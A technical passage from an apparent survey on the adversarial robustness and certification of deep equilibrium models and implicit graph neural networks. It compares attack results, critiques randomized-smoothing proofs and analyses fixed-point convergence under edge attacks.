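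The lowest figures also change the comparison with ordinary networks. Yang and colleagues compared two standard image classifiers with stacked layers, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10, with equilibrium models of the same size that average their states. All the models had adversarial training. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including Square and two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

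| Model | Parameters | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.5 | 53.6 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Equilibrium, large | 10 million | 79.7 | 47.1 | 48.4 | 47.1 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.1 | 56.6 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Equilibrium, extra large | 48 million | 81.2 | 51.7 | 54.1 | 51.7 |

AutoAttack usually lowers accuracy more than PGD does, and it did for both ordinary networks, but it lowered accuracy less than PGD for both equilibrium models. Yang and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack overfits to inaccurate gradient estimates. Under AutoAttack alone, the larger equilibrium model would beat WideResNet-34-10 by almost two points. When each model is scored by its lower accuracy under the two attacks, the larger equilibrium model is half a point behind WideResNet-34-10, and the smaller one is 1.4 points behind ResNet-18.

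Adversarial training thus made equilibrium models about as robust as ordinary networks but somewhat less accurate on clean images, so the fixed point gave no visible advantage. The equilibrium models may even be less robust than this comparison suggests, because the attacks on them were newer, as with the graph defences.

Average accuracy over several attacks is less informative than the minimum, because weak attacks raise the average. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?* (Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues, 2024) studied a related network that also settles into a steady state, but has several layers with feedback between them. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over several attacks and strengths, was 0.58. Ordinary networks of similar design scored 0.43 without adversarial training and about 0.60 with it. Under PGD, the adversarially trained networks were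 clearly more robust than the steady-state network, a difference the averages partly hide.

Mansingh and colleagues checked for obfuscation and found that PGD and AutoAttack gave similar results. They also varied the number of iterations. If settling into a steady state made the gradients vanish, PGD should do less damage as the number of iterations grows. It did more damage, which is good evidence that the gradients weren't vanishing for this reason.

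### Updating the image while the solver runs

Standard adversarial training looks only at the final state. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, tried to control the states before it as well. They started from the entropy of a prediction,

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to class $j$. Entropy is high when the model is undecided. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. On average, more than three quarters of clean images had lower entropy than their attacked versions.

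Their first method works at prediction time. After every second solver iteration, it does the following:

1. Compute the entropy of the prediction from the current state.
2. Take ten small gradient steps on the pixels to lower this entropy, staying within 8/255 of the image received.
3. Recompute the state from the updated image and continue.

This is much like a PGD attack that increases confidence instead of error. If the original attack has already made the wrong class the most likely, lowering the entropy may make the model more confident in that mistake.

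Yang and colleagues justify the method with a theory that links high entropy in a dynamical system to instability. But entropy in that theory measures how unpredictable a system's path is over time, and it is zero for any system that settles into a single fixed point. This quantity is different from a classifier's indecision about one image, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

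The second method changes only the training. It computes the loss from a randomly chosen solver iteration instead of always using the last. This also made training about 30% faster, because the solver can stop at the chosen iteration.

They tested both methods with standard adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant that also penalises differences between predictions for clean and attacked images. All the equilibrium models used the second-to-last state for prediction. The PGD figure is the lowest accuracy across 144 versions of the attack, which differed in where the unrolling started, how long it ran and how strongly it mixed old and new states. The table gives clean accuracy and the lower of the PGD and AutoAttack results, in per cent.

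| Model | Standard, clean | Standard, attacked | TRADES, clean | TRADES, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.5 | 48.5 | 81.5 | 49.1 |
| Equilibrium model | 77.9 | 47.6 | 74.9 | 50.3 |
| With image updates | 77.5 | 49.3 | 73.8 | 50.5 |
| With random states | 78.9 | 48.1 | 77.6 | 49.6 |
| With both | 80.6 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 51.5 |

The best equilibrium model beats ResNet-18 by 2.4 points under attack. TRADES alone put the equilibrium model 1.2 points ahead, so the new methods account for only half of the lead. They also raised clean accuracy by four points, which is arguably the more useful gain.

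With standard adversarial training, combining the two methods made the model almost four points less robust than using neither. Testing with PGD alone would not have revealed this, since the model kept 49.2% accuracy under PGD but only 43.8% under AutoAttack. Yang and colleagues suggest that TRADES suits their methods better, but the interaction remains unexplained. They report a single figure for each model, with no spread over repeated training runs, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

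### Did the attacks account for the updated image?

Yang and colleagues attacked the model with its image updates switched on, so the attacks started from the states that those updates produced. But the gradient estimate followed only a few applications of the layer. It left out how changing an original pixel would alter the later image updates, which can amount to 40 gradient steps per image.

They considered BPDA, a standard technique for approximating the gradient of a step that an attack cannot differentiate, unnecessary because the updates are part of the forward calculation only. This reason is insufficient, because the updates change the prediction and an attacker could try to steer them.

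Their transfer tests suggest that the attacks hardly adapted to the updates. The best model had 55.18% accuracy under PGD attacks computed with the updates on, and 55.19% under attacks computed on the same weights with the updates off. Either the updates barely affect which attack is best, or the gradient estimate did not capture their effect well enough for the attacks to exploit it.

The gain from the image updates also depended on the attack. On these weights, the updates added 4.1 points of accuracy under PGD but only 1.9 under AutoAttack. An attack that differentiates through the updates might reduce the gain further.

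Square left 67% of 1,000 test images correctly classified, far more than PGD did, so there is no sign of a collapse like the earlier one to 5.95%. But Yang and colleagues list separate Square results for different unrolling settings, even though a gradient-free attack does not need unrolling. Square may therefore have searched for errors in the unrolled output instead of the defended model's actual prediction, which would make it a weaker check.

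The updates are also expensive. They reduced prediction speed from 94.9 to 11.7 images per second.

### Would exact gradients solve the problem?

McCallum and colleagues designed their reversible equilibrium model to make training more stable, but it would also help an attacker. Its solver keeps two states, $y$ and $z$, and updates them in turn:

$$y_{n+1}=(1-\beta)y_n+\beta f(z_n,x),\qquad z_{n+1}=(1-\beta)z_n+\beta f(y_{n+1},x).$$

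Starting from the last pair of states, the model can recover each earlier pair with simple algebra, so it can differentiate through every step it took without storing them. "Exact" means that the gradient is correct for this finite calculation, whether or not it reached a fixed point. In the example with $f(z,x)=-2z+x$, differentiating through the eight simple iterations would also give the correct slope of $-85$, rather than the fixed point's slope of $1/3$.

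This should remove the errors that come from an unconverged solver. It should also give exact gradients at any intermediate state, so an attacker could test early exit or averaging without estimating gradients. Rounding remains a small problem because each backward step divides by $1-\beta$, so with $\beta=0.9$ a rounding error can grow tenfold per step. McCallum and colleagues limit this by doing the solver's additions and subtractions at higher numerical precision.

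These benefits for attack tests are an inference, since the main experiments include no attacks. They measure language modelling and clean image classification, where a model with 10 million parameters reached 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Exact gradients would make a robustness test more reliable without making the model robust. Even an exact gradient can be too small or too erratic to guide an attack, so a test would still need a gradient-free attack such as Square.

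An attacker also does not strictly need a reversible model. Saving memory matters in training, but someone testing a model can store all eight solver steps and differentiate through them. The reversible design reduces the memory this requires, especially for long runs.

Another recent design, from *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models*, shortens the solver's run. Lin, Ling and colleagues (2026) record the states that a trained equilibrium model passes through on its way to the fixed point, then train a second model, the student, to jump from any of these states directly to that point. On the ImageNet photo dataset, the student reached 47.1% accuracy with one evaluation of its network, 58.3% with two and 74.0% with eight. A comparable equilibrium model reached 1.4%, 9.7% and 71.3%.

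The student's calculation takes only one to eight steps, so it can be differentiated like an ordinary network without the fixed-point formula. The formula would also be inappropriate, because the student's output may not be a fixed point of its own layer. The main experiments of Lin and colleagues don't include attacks either, so the student's robustness is unknown.

The student would not automatically inherit any robustness of the original model, because it learns to match that model along recorded paths, and an attacked image may produce a path unlike any of them. Adversarial training could also make the student harder to train. Lin and colleagues warn that a less stable original model may need more accurate solving or stronger regularisation before a student can learn from it, and adversarial training stopped the solver from converging in the first study by Yang and colleagues.

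## Certifying predictions by a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can certify equilibrium models that are too large for the deterministic methods. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has the model classify every copy, and predicts the class with the most votes.

### The certified radius

If $f$ is the original model, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\epsilon)=c\big),\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

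Each pixel value gets its own normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the top class gets at least a share $p>\tfrac12$ of the votes, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the prediction of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$, because 90% of normally distributed values lie less than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

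The proof is based on the worst case, the model that would lose votes fastest as the image moves. In that model, a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack separates the top class from the rest. If the top class has 90% of the votes, this boundary lies $1.28\sigma$ from the image, and moving the image that far ties the vote. Any other model with the same vote share keeps its majority at least that far, so with $\sigma=0.5$, the certified radius is 0.64.

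The certificate covers the vote $g$, not a single run of $f$. The original model might misclassify the clean image, or change its prediction after a tiny alteration, and still classify most noisy copies correctly. Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to use the vote for predictions too. Prediction takes fewer copies than certification, but the vote abstains if the result is too close. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

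The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, which is useful for equilibrium models. It applies to whatever the solver returns after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the solver has converged. The certificate also uses no gradients, so misleading gradients don't affect it.

The model must classify noisy images well, so it normally trains on them. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. Gao and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a large equilibrium model and their faster version of the vote. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

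| Noise $\sigma$ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 86 | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 54 | 45 | 23 |
| 1.0 | 46 | 41 | 34 | 23 |

These are $\ell_2$ radii. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a radius of 0.5 covers changing every value by about 2.3/255. The adversarially trained models in the previous section were attacked with changes of 8/255, but their accuracy was not guaranteed.

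### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute the exact vote share of a large network, so the method estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 copies to choose the top class, then 100,000 fresh ones to estimate its share. They replace the observed share with a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true share at most 0.1% of the time. For example, with 9,000 votes out of 10,000, the bound is about 0.89, and the certified radius for $\sigma=0.5$ falls from 0.64 to 0.61.

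The sample size also limits the radius. If all $n$ votes agree, the bound is $0.001^{1/n}$, which allows a radius of at most $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000 votes and $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000. This limit explains the zeros in the table.

The calculation requires independent votes, so an equilibrium model has to solve every noisy copy from scratch. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues used 10,000 copies with 30 solver steps each, so certifying one image took 300,000 steps, or 12.9 seconds for their large model. An ImageNet image took 88 seconds, with 14 steps per copy of the Broyden solver, which needs more computation per step.

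### Serialized Random Smoothing

The noisy copies all come from the same image, so their fixed points should be close together. Gao and colleagues' method, Serialized Random Smoothing (SRS), therefore starts each solve from the solution for an earlier copy instead of from zero. After a longer first solve, one to three steps per copy are usually enough.

The shortcut makes the votes depend on one another. In the extreme case, where the solver returned its starting state unchanged, all 10,000 votes would repeat the first one and together provide no more information than a single vote.

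SRS corrects for this as follows:

1. Count the votes $N_A$ for the top class, using the fast solver.
2. Choose some of the noisy copies at random and classify them again with the full solver, starting from zero.
3. Among the re-checked votes for the top class, count how many the full solver rejects, and compute an upper confidence bound $\bar p_m$ on the rejection rate.
4. Keep only $(1-\bar p_m)N_A$ votes and calculate the radius from these.

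The correction subtracts enough votes to allow for wrong ones among the other votes, without identifying which they are. Suppose the top class has 9,000 of 10,000 votes and the method discards 5% of those 9,000. That leaves 8,550 votes, a share of 0.855. Ignoring the confidence margin on the final share, the radius for $\sigma=0.5$ falls from 0.64 to 0.53.

The observed rejection rate would be below 5% in this case. If 900 of the re-checked votes were for the top class and the full solver rejected 25 of them (2.8%), the upper bound would be about 5%. Even if the solver rejected none, the method would discard 0.8%.

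Starting every solve from the clean image's fixed point would make the votes independent, but the correction would still be necessary. Cohen and colleagues' theorem also requires $f$ to be the same function before and after the attack, and this solver would start from a different point for an attacked image. Gao and colleagues tried this variant, and it certified fewer images. With one step per copy, accuracy at radius 0 was 56%, compared with 63% when each solve started from an earlier noisy copy.

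### Does the proof deal with dependent votes?

By Theorem 3.1, an SRS certificate is correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is 0.1% in the experiments. This guarantee applies to the full solver's vote, so a user who also makes predictions with the fast solver needs a similar correction for those predictions.

The proof in Gao and colleagues' appendix has a gap because it treats the number of wrong votes as exactly $p_mN_A$, where $p_m$ is the probability of a wrong vote. The actual number varies around this value, and can vary a lot if one bad starting state makes several later votes wrong. The confidence bound in step 3 also assumes the re-checked votes are independent, which they may not be.

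Re-checking a truly random selection of votes can close the gap. After the fast solver has cast its 10,000 votes, the number of wrong ones is fixed, so a random selection gives a valid upper bound on that number even if the votes influenced one another. Subtracting this bound from the fast solver's count for the top class gives a lower bound on the full solver's count. The full solver's votes are independent, so the usual confidence bound applies to them.

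Gao and colleagues' main text says the selection is random, but the printed algorithm does not show how the selection is made. The first batch of copies gets the full number of solver steps, so re-checking mainly that batch would make the fast solver look more reliable than it is. The algorithm also chooses the top class from the same votes that it uses to estimate the share. Setting aside 100 votes for choosing the class, as Cohen and colleagues do, would avoid this problem.

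In practice, the correction seems to be large enough. Gao and colleagues compared the fast and full solvers on all the votes, and the estimated rejection rate was always above the actual one. Their attacks also failed to change any certified prediction, although failed attacks are weaker evidence.

The largest reported radii also exceed what the paper's printed formulas allow. An appendix gives 1,000 as the number of re-checked votes. Even if all 10,000 votes agree and the full solver confirms all 1,000, the formulas allow a radius of only about $2.3\sigma$, which is 1.15 for the main CIFAR-10 experiments and 2.3 for ImageNet. Yet the paper reports that SRS with three steps certified 11% of CIFAR-10 images at 1.5 and 11% of ImageNet images at 3.0, both equal to $3\sigma$. Re-checking all 10,000 votes would raise the limit only to just under $2.9\sigma$. The experiments must have used a different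 calculation or different settings, so the results below leave out radii above the limit.

### Certified accuracy and speed

The first table covers the large model on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.5$. All the equilibrium models in it use Anderson's solver. Accuracy is in per cent, and times are per image.

| CIFAR-10 model | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 30 steps | 67 | 55 | 45 | 23 | 12.89 s |
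| Standard, 5 steps | 50 | 41 | 32 | 15 | 2.59 s |
| SRS, 3 steps | 66 | 54 | 45 | 23 | 2.55 s |
| SRS, 1 step | 63 | 53 | 45 | 22 | 1.79 s |
| ResNet-110 | 65 | 54 | 41 | 23 | not given |

The second covers ImageNet with $\sigma=1$ and Broyden's solver.

| ImageNet model | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 14 steps | 45 | 39 | 33 | 22 | 88.33 s |
| Standard, 5 steps | 39 | 33 | 28 | 19 | 31.77 s |
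| SRS, 3 steps | 44 | 39 | 33 | 22 | 27.48 s |
| SRS, 1 step | 40 | 34 | 32 | 21 | 15.21 s |

With three steps, SRS is 5.1 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 times faster on ImageNet, and loses at most one point of accuracy. With one step, it is 7.2 and 5.8 times faster and loses up to five points. The standard model stopped after five steps takes about as long as SRS with three, but SRS's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 13 points higher at a radius of 0.5, so the improvement comes from the better starting states.

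The speed-up is smaller for the smaller CIFAR-10 model. Three-step SRS took 1.14 seconds instead of 3.08, which is 2.7 times faster, although the paper's text reports a sevenfold speed-up. The text also reports that one-step SRS improved certified robustness on ImageNet, but the results show a small loss at these radii.

The equilibrium model does about as well as ResNet-110, an ordinary network with 110 layers. It leads by four points at a radius of 0.5 and by two points or less at the other radii in the table. The fixed point gave no clear advantage in adversarial training either. The ordinary network is probably still faster to certify. Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network, but they used 100,000 votes and an older graphics card.

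The vote certifies many more images than the deterministic Lipschitz certificates at a radius of 108/255. SRS with three steps certified 52% of CIFAR-10 images, while the network of Revay and colleagues certified 21%. However, the networks differ in size and design, and a Lipschitz certificate, unlike the vote, has no failure probability.

Adversarial training can also improve the vote. For the small model with the full solver, it raised certified accuracy from 22% to 30% at a radius of 1.0. SRS with three steps kept almost all of this gain, at 29%.

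### Noise on graphs

For graphs, the noise adds each missing edge with probability $p_+$ and deletes each existing edge with probability $p_-$. The network classifies the nodes in thousands of these noisy graphs, and each node gets the class with the most votes. Geisler and colleagues used this kind of vote in their certificates for Soft Medoid.

The reasoning is similar to that for images, although the radius formula does not apply. Suppose $p_+=0.2$ and $p_-=0.6$, and an attacker adds one edge. The edge appeared in 20% of noisy graphs before the attack and appears in 40% after it. In the worst case, the top class gets its votes mainly from graphs without this edge. If the class had 90% of the votes, the worst case is that it won all the graphs without the edge (80%) and half of those with it (10%). After the attack, these two groups make up 60% and 20% of the noisy graphs, so the class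 keeps at least 80% of the votes. The same calculation shows that it needs about 98% of the votes to withstand 20 added edges.

If $p_++p_-=1$, an edge is equally likely to appear whether or not it was in the original graph. No edge attack can then affect the vote, but the noisy graphs also contain no information about the original edges.

Cora-ML has 7,981 edges and almost four million pairs of nodes with no edge between them. Even the milder noise setting in the example keeps only about 3,200 of the edges and adds about 790,000 false ones.

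In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to repair each noisy graph before the network classifies it. Their best method learns a similarity score from the nodes' features, deletes edges between dissimilar nodes and adds edges between similar ones. The guarantee still holds because the repair step and the network together count as the model $f$. The table shows the percentage of nodes certified as correct when the attacker may delete or add 20 edges.

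| Network | 20 deleted, plain | 20 deleted, repaired | 20 added, plain | 20 added, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 51.7 | 60.8 | 14.7 | 70.9 |
| Cora-ML | 48.8 | 61.4 | 14.0 | 71.2 |
| Pubmed | 58.7 | 66.2 | out of memory | 80.0 |

The results for added edges are a large improvement, but they may be weak evidence that the method uses the graph robustly. On Citeseer and Pubmed, certified accuracy was the same for 0 and 20 added edges. In the repaired versions of Cora-ML, 92% of links were within classes, compared with 85% in the original graph, so the repair does more than restore the original citations. It probably builds a largely new graph from the features, which an edge attack cannot change.

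If so, a network could resist edge attacks without a vote by using a graph built only from features. The main tables of certified accuracy don't include this comparison or a perceptron. The results for deleted edges are easier to interpret, because the noise adds no false edges and certified accuracy still falls as the attacker deletes more.

A vote taken after training also cannot undo poisoning. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) computed certificates from 10,000 noisy versions of graphs that Metattack had already altered. Such certificates cover further changes to the graph at prediction time, not the damage already done to the model's weights.

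### Ignoring uncertain votes

Lai and colleagues also discard low-confidence votes and calculate the certificate from each class's share of the remaining votes. A single-pixel example disproves their claim that the guarantee holds for any filter that depends only on the noisy input.

Suppose the pixel is 0 and $\sigma=1$. The model votes for class A below 0 and for class B above 2, and the filter discards everything in between. Class A gets 50% of the noisy copies and class B gets 2.3%, so A has 95.6% of the remaining votes and the formula gives a radius of 1.71. But raising the pixel to 1 puts it midway between the two regions, where the vote is tied, and any further increase makes B win.

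The error comes from rescaling the shares, since an attack can also change which votes pass the filter. Using the shares of all votes gives the correct radius:

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.5)-\Phi^{-1}(0.023)\big)=1.$$

The theorem for graphs rescales the shares in the same way. In the one-edge example, suppose the network votes for A when the new edge is absent and one particular genuine edge is deleted, and for B when the new edge is present. The filter discards all other votes. The theorem certifies A even though A leads by 48% to 20% before the attack and trails by 36% to 40% after it.

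For this reason, the table above leaves out the filtered results. The filter made little difference for added edges, but on CIFAR-10 it raised reported certified accuracy at a radius of 0.7 from 26.2% to 53.5%, a gain that has no valid guarantee.

### Votes without noise

A vote on graphs can also work without random noise. GNNCert, an earlier method that Lai and colleagues tested, uses a fixed rule to divide the edges into separate groups, so its certificate has no failure probability. The network classifies each node once per group, using only the edges in that group. Adding or deleting an edge affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote per node. If 15 of 20 votes go to the top class and 5 to the next, changing four edges cannot overturn the result.

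With 20 groups on Cora-ML, GNNCert certified 65.1% of nodes against seven changed edges, and repairing the groups from node features raised this to 74.2%. On a network of 2.4 million Amazon products, a related method certified 83.4% of nodes against 20 changed edges.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, use the same idea against poisoning by training a separate network on each group. Using more groups lets the vote tolerate more changes, up to about half the number of groups, but gives each network less data to learn from. With more than 50 groups, the graphs for Cora-ML have almost no connections left, and accuracy drops to that of a perceptron. Dividing the labels also lowers accuracy, which was close to 40% with 80 groups, compared with about 79% for one network trained on all the labels.

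The remedy adds predicted edges and labels to each group, which improved the guarantees against both kinds of poisoning on several networks. The predictions for a group must not use edges or labels from other groups that an attacker could change, because a single change could then affect several votes.

### Two uses of statistics

Liu groups RUNG and SRS under robust statistics, but they use statistics for different purposes. RUNG limits the influence of neighbours that an attacker may have chosen. SRS estimates how often a model gives a certain answer under noise that the defender generates. Its confidence bound accounts for sampling error, but not for an attacker who tampers with individual votes.

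Unlike RUNG, the noisy vote gives guarantees for individual predictions, but its confidence bound fails if the votes depend on one another and the correction does not account for this. Even a valid certificate may be useless if the model classifies noisy inputs badly, as plain voting did on graphs with many added edges.

The vote over separate groups of edges is closer to the usual robust statistics. The attacker can corrupt some votes completely but leaves the others untouched, so the majority stays the same until too many votes are corrupted. The median tolerates outliers for the same reason. With Gaussian noise, the attacker's change is present in every copy, so the guarantee comes instead from the limited effect that a small shift can have on the distribution of noisy images.

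The two approaches can also be combined, as in the certificates for Soft Medoid. Liu suggests that randomized smoothing could certify other models from the same programme, which would include RUNG.

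## Graph networks defined by a fixed point

Some graph networks are also equilibrium models, so an attacker can change the node features, the edges, or both. The best-known is IGNN, which Gu, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Graph Neural Networks*, define by the equation

$$Z=\phi(AZW+U(X)).$$

The state $Z$ has one row of hidden values per node, $A$ is the adjacency matrix, $W$ holds trained weights, and $U$ transforms each node's own features. IGNN applies the same layer until $Z$ stops changing, so information can travel along any number of edges, rather than at most two as in a two-layer network.

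### Why the adjacency matrix appears in the condition

Suppose that $\phi$ never stretches differences, which is true of ReLU and most other common choices. If two states differ by $\Delta Z$, one pass turns the difference into at most $A\,|\Delta Z|\,|W|$, where the bars replace every entry by its absolute value. After $k$ passes it is at most $A^k|\Delta Z||W|^k$. Powers of a non-negative matrix grow or shrink at a rate set by its largest eigenvalue $\lambda$, so the difference dies out if

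$$\lambda(A)\,\lambda(|W|)<1.$$

Gu and colleagues prove that exactly one fixed point then exists and that repeating the layer finds it. After each training update, they enforce a stricter but more easily checked condition by adjusting $W$ so that the total absolute weight feeding any hidden unit is at most $\kappa/\lambda(A)$, with $\kappa<1$. Geng and Kolter found that capping the factor by which they rescale the weights also made IGNN's training much more stable.

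*Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) treats the graph matrix as fixed, so the condition restricts only $W$. That is reasonable during training, but an attacker can change $A$ afterwards. A feature attack changes only $U(X)$, so the condition still holds, but an edge attack changes the map that the solver iterates.

### One edge can remove the fixed point

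In the four-paper graph, papers 1, 2 and 3 all link to one another and paper 4 has no links. Without self-links, $\lambda(A)=2$. If each paper has one hidden value, with $W=0.48$, $U(X)=1$ and a ReLU activation, then $\lambda(A)W=0.96$ and the hidden values of papers 1 to 3 settle at $1/(1-0.96)=25$.

Adding the false citation between papers 1 and 4 raises $\lambda(A)$ to 2.17 and the product to 1.04, and the network no longer has a fixed point. If the solver starts from zero, paper 1's value is about 190 after 50 passes and 1,655 after 100, so the output depends on when the solver stops.

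The change can be more abrupt in directed graphs. Gu and colleagues show that the network converges for any $W$ on a directed graph without cycles, because a disturbance can pass along only a finite number of links. If two papers are linked in only one direction, $\lambda(A)=0$. Adding the reverse link raises $\lambda(A)$ to 1, and a network with $W=2$ that used to converge may then diverge.

Adding one undirected edge raises the eigenvalue $\lambda(A)$ by at most 1, which matters less when $\lambda(A)$ is already large. But a node with $d$ links makes $\lambda(A)$ at least $\sqrt d$, so an attacker who gives one node 100 links makes it at least 10. If training used $\kappa=0.95$, convergence is guaranteed only while $\lambda(A)$ grows by less than about 5%. The model may still converge beyond that limit, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

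Unlike an attack after training, poisoning changes the eigenvalue $\lambda(A)$ that training uses to limit the weights. The fixed point still exists, but a larger eigenvalue forces smaller weights, so information from distant nodes fades faster.

All of this follows from the equations. Gu and colleagues' main experiments include no attacks, so it is an open question how easily an attacker could stop a trained IGNN from converging on a real graph.

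### What degree normalisation prevents

Later papers usually write IGNN with the normalised matrix $\hat A$ from the graph convolutional layer. Its largest eigenvalue is 1 for every undirected graph, so the condition becomes $\lambda(|W|)<1$. Changing edges cannot violate the condition, provided the network recomputes the normalisation afterwards.

*Unifying Label-inputted Graph Neural Networks with Deep Equilibrium Models* (Luo, Duan and colleagues, 2022) gives another condition that does not depend on the edges: the squared entries of $W$ sum to less than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. This is far stricter than necessary with $\hat A$. For the 2,485 papers in Cora, it requires the Frobenius norm of $W$ to be below 0.02, although any Frobenius norm below 1 is enough.

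Normalisation ensures that a solution exists, but it does not protect the prediction. We return to the four papers, with $\hat A$, $W=0.9$ and no nonlinear function. $U(X)$ is 1 for papers 1 to 3 and −1 for paper 4, and the sign of the final state decides the class.

| Paper | Before the false citation | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 4 | −10 | 2.1 |

The solver converges to a unique fixed point in both cases, but paper 4 changes class.

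### EIGNN and changed features

Liu, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *EIGNN*, removed the nonlinear function and built the condition into the weights:

$$Z=\gamma\,\hat A Z G+X,\qquad G=\frac{F^\top F}{\|F^\top F\|_F+\epsilon}.$$

Here $F$ is an unrestricted trained matrix, $\gamma$ is at most 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that keeps the size of $G$ below 1. The equation is linear, so EIGNN can compute the solution directly from the eigenvectors of $\hat A$ and $G$. An attacker also gets correct gradients, without the errors that an unconverged solver causes.

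Liu and colleagues attacked EIGNN, IGNN and H2GCN on three graphs of university web pages, each with 183 to 251 nodes. H2GCN has a fixed number of layers and was designed for heterophilous graphs. The attacks took place after training, changed only node features, and targeted the nodes that each model had classified correctly. The table gives accuracy in per cent under a single-step gradient attack at the largest budget, 0.01.

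| Network | EIGNN, clean | EIGNN, attacked | H2GCN, clean | H2GCN, attacked | IGNN, clean | IGNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell | 85.1 | 72.7 | 82.2 | 2.2 | 61.4 | 57.3 |
| Texas | 84.6 | 74.6 | 84.8 | 7.3 | 58.4 | 53.5 |
| Wisconsin | 86.9 | 70.0 | 85.9 | 4.1 | 53.5 | 47.3 |

EIGNN is far more robust than H2GCN here. But IGNN lost only 4 to 6 points, compared with 10 to 17 for EIGNN, so EIGNN's lead over IGNN comes from its higher clean accuracy. That lead may be partly due to tuning, because *Implicit vs Unfolded Graph Neural Networks* reports clean accuracies of 76% to 83% for IGNN on the same three networks.

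The attacks also look weak. PGD with 15 steps should lower accuracy at least as much as a single-step attack, yet H2GCN's accuracy on Cornell was 25.7% under PGD and 2.2% under the single-step attack. PGD was also no stronger than the single-step attack against EIGNN at this budget, so a better attack might lower EIGNN's accuracy.

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues trained and evaluated EIGNN and IGNN on artificial chains of nodes with two levels of random noise in the features. EIGNN was more accurate at both levels.

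They attribute the robustness to infinite depth, which makes a prediction depend less on nearby nodes. The limit on feedback is another possible reason. They used $\gamma=0.8$ on the web-page networks, so a change in the features can move the state by at most $1/(1-0.8)=5$ times the size of that change, although the final classifier can amplify this further. More iterations do not always reduce sensitivity. In *Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (2025), an implicit graph network for linear programs became much more sensitive between the first and eighth iterations, for all five kinds of perturbation tested.

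The web-page networks are also a poor test of whether a model uses edges. *Implicit vs Unfolded Graph Neural Networks* reports that a perceptron, which ignores edges, reaches 81% to 85% on them, close to EIGNN's clean accuracy.

### Changed edges in practice

The same paper tested both implicit networks on graphs that Metattack had poisoned by changing 20% of the edges. On Cora, an ordinary graph convolutional network reached 57.4% accuracy, IGNN 61.5% and EIGNN 65.2%. On Citeseer, they reached 60.4%, 64.7% and 68.4%. TWIRLS outperformed all three, with about 70% on both datasets.

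The fixed point may therefore help a little, but this transfer attack did not exploit either equilibrium equation. The attack changed edges before training, so the results also do not show whether changing edges can stop a trained IGNN from converging.

### Fix-GCN and its spectral filter

Khan, Ben Hamza and Youssef (2025), in *Fixed-Point Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, derived a defence called Fix-GCN from a filter on the graph. Any set of node values is a sum of patterns, the eigenvectors of $L=I-\hat A$, where $\hat A$ here leaves out self-links. A pattern with an eigenvalue $\lambda$ near 0 varies smoothly along the edges, and one with an eigenvalue near 2 differs sharply between linked nodes. The filter multiplies each pattern by

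$$h_s(\lambda)=\frac{1}{(1+s)\lambda-s\lambda^2},\qquad 0<s<1,$$

which favours the smooth ones. Applying it to the features $X$ amounts to solving

$$H=PH+X,\qquad P=(1-s)\hat A+s\hat A^2.$$

However, every graph has a pattern with $\lambda=0$, for which the filter divides by zero. In a connected graph, this pattern is proportional to $\sqrt{d_i}$. The equation has no solution if the features contain any of this pattern, and non-negative word features normally do. Khan and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues of $P$ are at most 1 in absolute value, which rules out exponential growth but not the steady growth of this pattern.

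The trained network avoids the problem because it never solves the equation. Fix-GCN has two layers, each with its own weights:

$$H^{(\ell+1)}=\sigma\big(PH^{(\ell)}W^{(\ell)}+X\widetilde W^{(\ell)}\big).$$

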